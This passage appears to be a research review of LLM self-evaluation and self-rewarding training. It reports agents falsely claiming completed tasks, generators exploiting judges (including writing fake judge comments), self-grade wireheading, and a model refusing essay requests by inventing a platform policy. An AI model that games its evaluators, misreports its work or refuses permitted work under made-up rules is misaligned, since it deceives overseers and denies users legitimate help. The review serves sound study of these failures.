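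Judges can correct some of their biases when asked to look for them. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, criticise their own verdicts and then judge again. The researchers tested seven biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers with invented citations. Results improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points.

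The seven biases did not include self-preference. Yin and colleagues only checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient toward a verdict labelled as its own than toward one labelled as another model's, and the difference was at most 0.8 points. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that such a label is a weak test, because the bias they found came from the model's place in the conversation. The critic also had outside help, because the prompt named the bias to look for. When the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", the gain on answer length fell from 4.6 points to 0.8, but the gains on answer order and emotional tone were as large as before.

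### Revising an answer without training

In self-refinement, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, often several times, without any change to its weights. In early experiments reported in *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models revise translations for up to ten rounds, accepting a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. Scores ran from −25 up to 0 for a perfect translation. In a sample that a person also marked, GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 points after ten rounds, while Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The models' own scores rose, but the human marks showed no measurable improvement.

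In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about diabetic mice that had become non-diabetic as one about healthy rats developing diabetes. Two revisions changed a few words but kept the mistake. The score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

Some of this growth follows from the rule for accepting revisions. The accepted score can only rise, so the gap has to widen if the true quality stays flat. But the models did improve at writing text that had to include about 30 given concepts, a task where errors are much easier to spot than in translation. GPT-3.5 included all the concepts in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% after five rounds, although its own estimate rose faster.

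Two other results from this period suggest the same thing. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Pan and colleagues found in 2024 that when a model revised essays using a model's scores, the scores rose while actual quality stagnated or declined. In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues cite that finding as the starting point for their tests of newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026).

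Revision helps if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A)·R − A·H

where A is the accuracy before revision, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils. It follows that revision helps only if A is below R/(R + H). On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at about 87%. It had started at 89%, so revising made it slightly worse. A model can be much better at fixing errors than at causing them and still lose accuracy, simply because it has more right answers to spoil.

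Zhang tested 29 open models. Always accepting a model's revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer did more harm than good. Some models did better with a rule that decided when to revise, but the rule was trained on answers already known to be right or wrong, so it relied on an outside reference.

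Stav and colleagues found that revision helped more. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and revision improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic problem that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors there, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. The table compares some of their results with Zhang's, as percentages of all questions.

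| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level exam | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4 | 43.0 | 28.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89.3 | 88.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The general claim that models can't correct their own reasoning no longer holds. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports significant gains on complex tasks without outside feedback, though correction using outside sources was more stable. Revision still works best where the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. On the expert-level exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed many answers, but the changes introduced almost as many errors as they fixed. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with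 a majority vote among several fresh answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Small models struggle to correct their mistakes even with help. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the correct answers to questions they had got wrong, and asked them to write hints that did not reveal those answers. The models then retried the questions using their own hints. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Even this small average gain may overstate the value of the hints, since the models retried only questions they had failed and could get some right by luck.

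### Agents that report their own progress

An agent that carries out tasks with software has to judge whether it has finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done what the customer asked. In about 36% of the failures, or about 6% of all conversations, the agent claimed success anyway, for instance by announcing a refund that it had never issued. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

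False claims accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that such checking discourages false claims, although Advani cautions that the telecoms tasks may differ in other ways.

Asking another model to read the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and none did much better than chance at telling false claims of success from real successes. A confident closing message made the judges more likely to believe that the agent had finished. A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns did much better, but it had been trained on outcomes from the database.

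*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes a small experiment on loops that build on such claims. An agent edited a web page over six rounds to attract more sign-ups from simulated users, whose responses it could not see directly. The researchers compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three runs of each. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Since the task called for a new change every round, the agent claimed improvement almost automatically.

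When the loop trusted the agent's claims, average sign-ups rose from 33 to a peak of 95, then fell to 77 as it kept accepting harmful changes. With a stronger model judging the changes by reading the files and edits, the average finished at 87. That model still accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that did. Keeping only changes that raised measured sign-ups led to an average of 113.

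The stronger judge could not make these decisions reliably, because nothing in the files showed how the simulated users would react. In a second task, the requirements, such as an email field and a set word count, were visible in the page itself. None of the changes the same judge accepted there were unproductive, compared with half of those accepted on the agent's word. A better judge therefore helped only a little in the first task and much more in the second, where it could see the evidence it needed.

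The outside measurement was also flawed. When the agent removed the step that verified users' email addresses, the simulator counted more sign-ups and treated this as an improvement. The stronger judge had rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts.

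## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its own verdicts?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of Goodhart's law in training, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores for the answers kept rising, but the large model's scores peaked and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one a smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Increasing the size of the smaller reward models led to better scores from the large model, but a KL penalty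 improved those scores no more than stopping earlier would have.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the possible gain to the amount of outside evidence behind the reward. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most proportional to

√min(K, log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of outside comparisons between answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With no outside comparisons, M is zero and so is the largest possible gain. This would rule out any benefit from self-judging, except that the model assumes a generator with no initial information about which answers are better. A language model with hidden knowledge doesn't fit that assumption, so only experiments can show whether its verdicts help.

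### Convincing mistakes

Zhou, in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-judging loop on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, using GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and marked them without the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers to the same question that it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds and checked the results on 1,319 test questions against an answer key that was not used in the loop.

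Zhou's main measure is the judge-truth gap, the share of answers accepted minus the share correct. Let A be the generator's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and N its false-negative rate, meaning the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction 1 − N of the right answers and a fraction F of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = A·(1 − N) + (1 − A)·F

Subtracting A from both sides gives

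judge-truth gap = (1 − A)·F − A·N

Before training, the model was right 20.9% of the time. It accepted 96.4% of its right answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones, so N was 0.036 and F was 0.651. Right answers therefore contributed 0.209 × 0.964 = 0.201 to the pass rate, and wrong ones contributed 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.515. The total, 0.716, matches the pass rate Zhou measured. The pass rate was already 51 points higher than the model's accuracy, almost entirely because of false acceptances. In *SLMJury* (2026), false acceptances also made up 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges.

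The same figures show that the model could learn little from these verdicts. Only 28% of the accepted answers were right, and 97% of the rejected ones were wrong. If the training pairs had the same mix, about 70% of them paired two wrong answers, which teaches the model only what kind of mistake the judge accepts. Another 27% favoured a right answer over a wrong one. Only about 2% did the reverse, which may be why accuracy stagnated instead of falling.

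After training, the pass rate was 94% and accuracy was 20.2%, so the gap had grown to 73.5 points. This growth is better evidence of a harmful loop than the initial gap. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it can't make them diverge further from the truth during training.

The pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the answers changed. To find out which, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers to a sample of 128 questions, written before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had changed. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from a similar experiment, in which the model had to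 find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and method but used the answer key to choose the better answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge-truth gap changed by less than 1 point. In the matching run with the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points but accuracy did not improve, so the verdicts caused the inflation. However, even perfect marking taught the model very little in this set-up, so the experiment could not have shown a large benefit from self-judging.

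### What happens when the model can reason

Qwen3-4B can solve about 93% of these problems when it reasons through them. Zhou kept its accuracy near 20% by switching off its reasoning mode and asking for a short structured answer, to see how the loop behaves when the generator makes many mistakes. When the models could reason, their accuracy was 76% to 88% before training, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points.

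Zhou explains the difference with a bound that the paper calls falsifiable:

judge-truth gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

But no experiment could violate this inequality. A judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy can never exceed one minus the accuracy. The version that uses accuracy before training could fail, but only if accuracy fell during training. The experiments do show how close the gap comes to its maximum.

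| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | none |

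Even in the run with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was small mainly because the model gave few wrong answers. Reasoning therefore offers no protection on problems that the model often gets wrong.

An experiment on programming supports this. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning switched on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and judged them without running them. A program picked at random passed the unit tests 27% of the time, and the model's acceptance rate was 20 points higher. The program it rated best of the 16 passed 29% of the time, but the acceptance rate for these top-rated programs was 59 points higher than their pass rate. The experiment involved selection but no training, so the evidence for inflation under natural conditions doesn't yet include a full loop of training a model on its own verdicts.

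The outcome also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the mathematics loop with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using five random seeds. In three runs the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, and in the other two it stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy remained near 24% in all five, so even the runs without inflation did not produce a better model. The inflated Gemma runs also wrote longer answers, whereas the accepted mistakes in the Qwen runs had become shorter, so a developer who monitored only for growing length would have missed the problem in Qwen.

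### Why adding more judges helps so little

If the generator had learned to exploit a quirk of its own judge, a different judge should reject the wrong answers. Zhou gave the answers to judges from other model families and to a larger Qwen model. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run where the effect was weakest.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
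| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma together, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

After training, the three-judge panel accepted an average of 65% of mistakes across the three runs. Even in the weakest run, requiring all three judges to agree rejected barely more mistakes than using Llama alone. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 47% of mistakes.

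Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those but only 20% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If the judges erred independently, three of them would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three all accept 26% because they tend to be fooled by the same answers. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 51%. The same reasoning applies to a majority vote, or to any other rule under which an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

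When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A 14B judge that had no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

Zhou's theory assumes that one shared signal drives all the verdicts, which is only partly true. Llama's false-positive rate rose by just 9 points in the table. Wang also found weaker transfer when a Llama judge graded mistakes that Qwen judges had accepted. On a scale where 0 means Llama accepted no more mistakes than before training and 1 means it accepted all of them, mistakes accepted by the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. Those accepted by the weakest scored 0.05 for one generator and −0.18 for another. The generator may be exploiting flaws specific to the weak judge, whereas mistakes that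 get past a strong judge are more likely to get past others too.

### Committing to an answer first

When the judge was told only to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the generator's, and to accept only if the two matched. The rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the generator's answer. This test used 128 questions, and 1.2% represents about one accepted wrong answer. On the full test set, Zhou tried a stricter version that hid the generator's answer until the judge had finished its own. The judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

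On Zhou's account, a judge that sees an answer first becomes anchored to it. Its "own" solution then tends to arrive at the answer it has just read. A committed answer that doesn't depend on the generator's prevents this, and it also puts a limit on false acceptances. The judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, which can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes at all. Therefore

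false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy

For a judge that solves 93% of the problems, the limit on the false-positive rate is 7%, though this strictly depends on the judge's accuracy on questions the generator got wrong, which may be lower. The actual rate was below the limit because two wrong answers to the same question are often different. A false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above the limit, so the judge that was told to solve the problem itself can't have done so independently.

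For a judge that solves only 30% of the problems, the limit is 70%, which provides little protection. Such a judge would also reject about 70% of the right answers, because it wouldn't have found them itself. Commit-first judging can therefore make a weak judge worse. In the programming experiment, the judge had to outline its own solution before marking a program. This reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 38 to 23 points but increased it for the 1.7B judge from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong and it was usually comparing programs with an incorrect solution.

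The method also prevents inflation when used as a training reward. When Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy barely changed, as with the ordinary judge.

Two features of the experiment may make the remedy look better than it would be in practice. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while in the Gemma runs the judge that solved the problems itself could use up to 2,048, which Zhou notes it needed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation. More importantly, the judge could reason through the problems but the generator could not. Developers would normally let both reason, and the rule would then reward agreement between two attempts by the same model, so a mistake that the model makes consistently would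 pass.

### Longer training

Accuracy in Zhou's experiments stalled but did not fall, even over five rounds. Longer reinforcement learning can do more damage. Wang trained two small Qwen generators on the same kind of mathematics problems for at least 150 steps, with various frozen judges and no KL penalty. In the pairing closest to self-judging, the generator and judge came from the same family and each had 1.5 billion parameters. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99%. Accuracy started at 61%, never rose more than 4 points above that, and ended at 43%.

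With a stronger judge of 7 billion parameters, the same generator started and finished at 61%. When a generator of 0.5 billion parameters was trained with its smallest judge, which had 1 billion parameters, its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost everything. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less severely (a rank correlation of −0.69). When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the larger generator gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The failure to improve can therefore be attributed to the judge only for the larger generator.

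Wang's results also show that a loop can seem to work when it doesn't. Early in training, the share of sampled answers that were right often rose by 10 to 20 points. In the four combinations Wang examined more closely, this was mostly sharpening, meaning that the model gave its most likely answer more consistently, but the accuracy of that answer did not measurably change.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%. It peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, and then declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. An imperfect judge can evidently improve a model,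 but developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

The generator learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the answer had already passed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers also trained the same model to argue against each answer before the judge ruled, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, report that a single model trained on a judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it.

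The size of the problem varies a lot between judges. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared judges for agents that operate a computer, where fixed rules could check whether the agent had completed each task. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate given by one judge rose by 30.1 points, while real success rose by only 5.1. With the paper's proposed judge, the figures were 13.7 and 9.5, so most of the apparent progress was real.

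### When the grade is part of what the model learns

In the experiments above, the generator earned a higher reward by changing its answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies a shortcut that becomes available when training also rewards the model for the grade it writes. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task.

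Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were trained for 500 rounds on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence news summaries. In the self-grading condition, the model wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1, and this grade was its entire reward. In a comparison condition, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure.

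On summaries, the self-graded Llama model soon earned a reward of about 0.95, while the measured quality of its work was about 0.05. A model trained on the outside measure reached a quality of about 0.20. Quality here is word overlap with a reference summary, so even a good summary can score low. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so the incentive accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation and ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest. On film reviews, self-graded models inflated their grades much less, by about 0.20. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

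Africa and Ting also prove that inflation is the best strategy under these conditions. If the model can always give itself a 1, and honest work earns at most r, then giving itself the top grade earns at least 1 − r more than honest work, regardless of the answer's quality. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions. In the experiment, quite small models discovered the strategy within a few hundred rounds. After that, good and bad answers earned the same reward, so training no longer taught the models anything about the task.

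Developers can avoid this failure by not training the model on the grades it writes. Yuan and colleagues' loop, for example, made highly graded answers more likely but did not directly reward the model for giving high grades. The grading could still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce the answers and the grades.

### Judges that reason before they score

Judges that reason before scoring are more accurate on standard tests, so they might also be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests such as essays, which have no answer key. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. These judges then supplied the rewards for training other models, so this was not strictly a self-judging loop.

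Generators trained with judges that gave a score immediately followed the usual pattern, earning nearly the maximum reward from the judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge only delayed this, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the generators' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with the judge's reward. Tests of the judges alone would not have predicted the difference. A 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a 4B judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only the 4B judge produced a generator that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

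Liu and colleagues found that the Llama generator trained with this judge had stopped doing what users asked. When a user asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, claiming that a platform policy prohibited essays. It then wrote a fake marker for the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. They inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. gpt-oss-120b still gave the answers high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

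The strategy also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where this 8B model scored 89.6% on creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Reasoning judges produced such generators only if they had learned from the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When judges were trained on its scores alone, generators exploited them in the usual way, earning high rewards from the judge but low scores from gpt-oss-120b. The difference may arise because judges that copied the larger model's reasoning also copied its blind spots, so the same outputs fooled both.

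This is a warning about how researchers measure the problem. Gao and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* also treat a stronger model's verdicts as the truth, and by that standard the training with reasoning judges succeeded. A stronger judge can reveal that a weaker one is being fooled, but its approval doesn't show that the answers are good. Commit-first judging helps little with essays, because it needs a final answer that a program can compare with the judge's own.

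## What happens when agreement or confidence is the reward?

For the first few hundred training steps, rewarding a model for agreeing with itself or being confident can work about as well as rewarding it for correct answers. In longer runs, accuracy usually falls, sometimes to almost zero, because a model can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. Some changes to the method have prevented this decline in published experiments, but most of those experiments were short.

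### The rewards

Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which uses majority voting as its reward. At about the same time, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same reward under the name Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). A study by He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. In the table, pₜ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, yₜ is the token it chose, and T is the length of the answer.

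| Reward | Formula | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most frequent one, otherwise 0 | TTRL, SRT |
| Self-certainty | average of KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Intuitor |
| Token entropy | −average of H(pₜ) | RENT |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σ log pₜ(yₜ) | EM-RL |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T) | RLSC |

U is the distribution that gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens.

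Self-certainty and entropy usually move together, but they measure different things. Writing out the divergence gives

KL(U ‖ p) = −log V − (1/V) · Σ log p(v)

so self-certainty depends mostly on how firmly the model rules out the tokens it doesn't want. Suppose there are only four tokens. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 is more confident by entropy than one that gives them 0.6, 0.399, 0.0005 and 0.0005 (0.59 against 0.68, where lower means more confident). By self-certainty the second model is far more confident, scoring 2.77 against 0.90, because it has almost excluded two of the tokens.

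Majority voting assumes that a model's wrong answers vary while its right answers match. Confidence rewards assume that a model is more confident when it is right. Unlike voting, they also score every word of the reasoning, so a model can raise its reward by changing its wording without changing its final answer.

### Early gains

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 16 problems per step, with 32 sampled answers to each. They tested it on American competition problems that were not in the training data. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. When they trained on MATH, a set of 12,000 problems, or on 919 older competition problems, SRT essentially matched the best results from training on true answers. When they trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy that true answers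 produced.

He and colleagues found the same early result with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller, general model also trained on DAPO. On three competition tests, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or exceeded training on true answers.

Some of these gains probably come from learning how to present an answer. He and colleagues cite an earlier explanation like this, and the results in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fit it. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 28% of the school problems in GSM8K before training and between 78% and 94% after training on DAPO, depending on the reward. Since it improved this much with every reward, it probably already had the ability to solve most of the problems.

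### The same answer to every question

On DAPO, SRT's accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600, before the model had finished its first pass through the problems. Accuracy then fell sharply, while a model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. When accuracy fell, the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes, and on DAPO with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

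This is worse than the ceiling implied by Theorem 1, which is the accuracy of a majority vote by the starting model. In most of He and colleagues' 25 single-question runs, the model just became more confident in its first answer, as the theorem predicts. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, which used thousands of questions, the model began giving different questions the same answer.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that when agreement is the reward, a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward. On any one question, the model gets no more reward for consistently answering "1" than for consistently giving the right answer. But learning to answer "1" to everything also increases its reward on questions it has never seen, whereas reinforcing its answer to one question doesn't help on the next.

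The training method may add to the problem. It adjusts each answer's probability according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question. When all 32 samples agree, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the model. Most of the training signal therefore comes from questions with split votes, and if agreement tracks correctness at all, these are the questions where the most common answer is least reliable. For example, if a hard problem gets 32 scattered answers and 0 appears three times, more than any other answer, those three samples get all the reward. This would help explain why collapse came sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems.

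*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure on science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved under majority voting, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the final answer in every sample was 0, whatever the question. In one sample, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but still answered 0. It received the full reward because the final answer in all the other samples was also 0.

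The model could evidently still do the calculation. To measure what else a model loses, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after it collapsed in mathematics training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward used in training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Reasoning about code (CRUX) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 → 2.8 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 51.1 → 50.2 |
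| Self-certainty | 68.4 → 2.8 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 48.8 → 29.7 |
| Token entropy | 76.6 → 2.8 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 50.2 → 28.1 |

Training with majority voting as the reward damaged almost only the model's final answers to mathematics problems. The model did about as well as before on everything else, so the fall from 73% to 3% exaggerates how much ability it lost. The incoherent text in the SRT run suggests that the damage can spread if training continues. Confidence rewards did more general harm, because the model learned to repeat itself and did so on other tasks too.

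### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

He et al. trained the same model on each of the five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each, and found three patterns of failure. With majority voting and self-certainty, the model declined gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

Rewarding sequence probability made the answers shorter and shorter, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores 0.35, while an answer of a hundred such tokens scores 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive, but both averaged rewards, token entropy and average log-probability, led to repetition instead. For example, an answer of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has an average log-probability of −0.22. Adding 200 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average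 to −0.05 without improving the answer.

Results differ on how long training stays stable when self-certainty is the reward. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, it collapsed in every setting, including one where a model that stayed stable under majority voting collapsed after about 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues also saw training collapse quickly. It lasted longer in runs by He and colleagues, possibly because of their separate tuning.

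But tuning did not remove the problem. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Taking more samples, which should make each vote more accurate, made the model collapse sooner. They then combined the most stable settings in one long run, and the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They suggest that the limit may be fundamental, though they tried this long run on only one small model.

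The usual KL penalty can do little to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001. By the formula for the model that maximizes the penalized reward, a reward of 1 then multiplies the odds of an answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so in theory the penalty has almost no effect.

### How long a model lasts

He et al. use the timing of collapse to measure how well a model's confidence tracks correctness before training. They train the model on majority votes and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the answer key. If the model tends to be confident when it is right, the votes should reinforce right answers for longer before it collapses.

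Models differ widely on this measure. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. In both families, a version with further supervised training lasted longer. The Llama version improved for a while before it collapsed, and more than 80% of the Qwen version's rewards still agreed with the answer key at the end of the run.

Among the seven models tested, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true answers, so the measure could help developers choose a model before a full training run. He et al. sped up the test with settings that cause collapse sooner, and it then used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers. But three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. He et al.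 also say the test needs no answer key, although their definition compares rewards with an answer key. A developer without a key could look for a sudden jump in the proxy reward, like the one in the SRT run.

Rahman and colleagues also found that majority voting affected model families very differently. Only the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 improved and stayed stable, while Llama-3.2-3B got worse. A base version of this Llama model did improve under majority voting after they first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions that reached the right answer. Training on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. Resistance to collapse therefore depends heavily on earlier training, which in this case included solutions checked against known answers.

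Even the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 can collapse. In the stable run, Rahman and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,024 questions, while the SRT run that collapsed used the 7-billion-parameter version and 17 times as many questions. Small training sets are known to make collapse less likely, so the stability may be due as much to the data as to the model.

### Fixed labels and easier questions

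Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training before accuracy fell. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the true answers to decide when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so this small sample was enough.

In another experiment, the starting model voted once on every problem, and those labels stayed fixed throughout training. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only on problems where the original vote was 1, so the incentive to collapse largely disappears. Training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT, but the labels can't improve as the model does.

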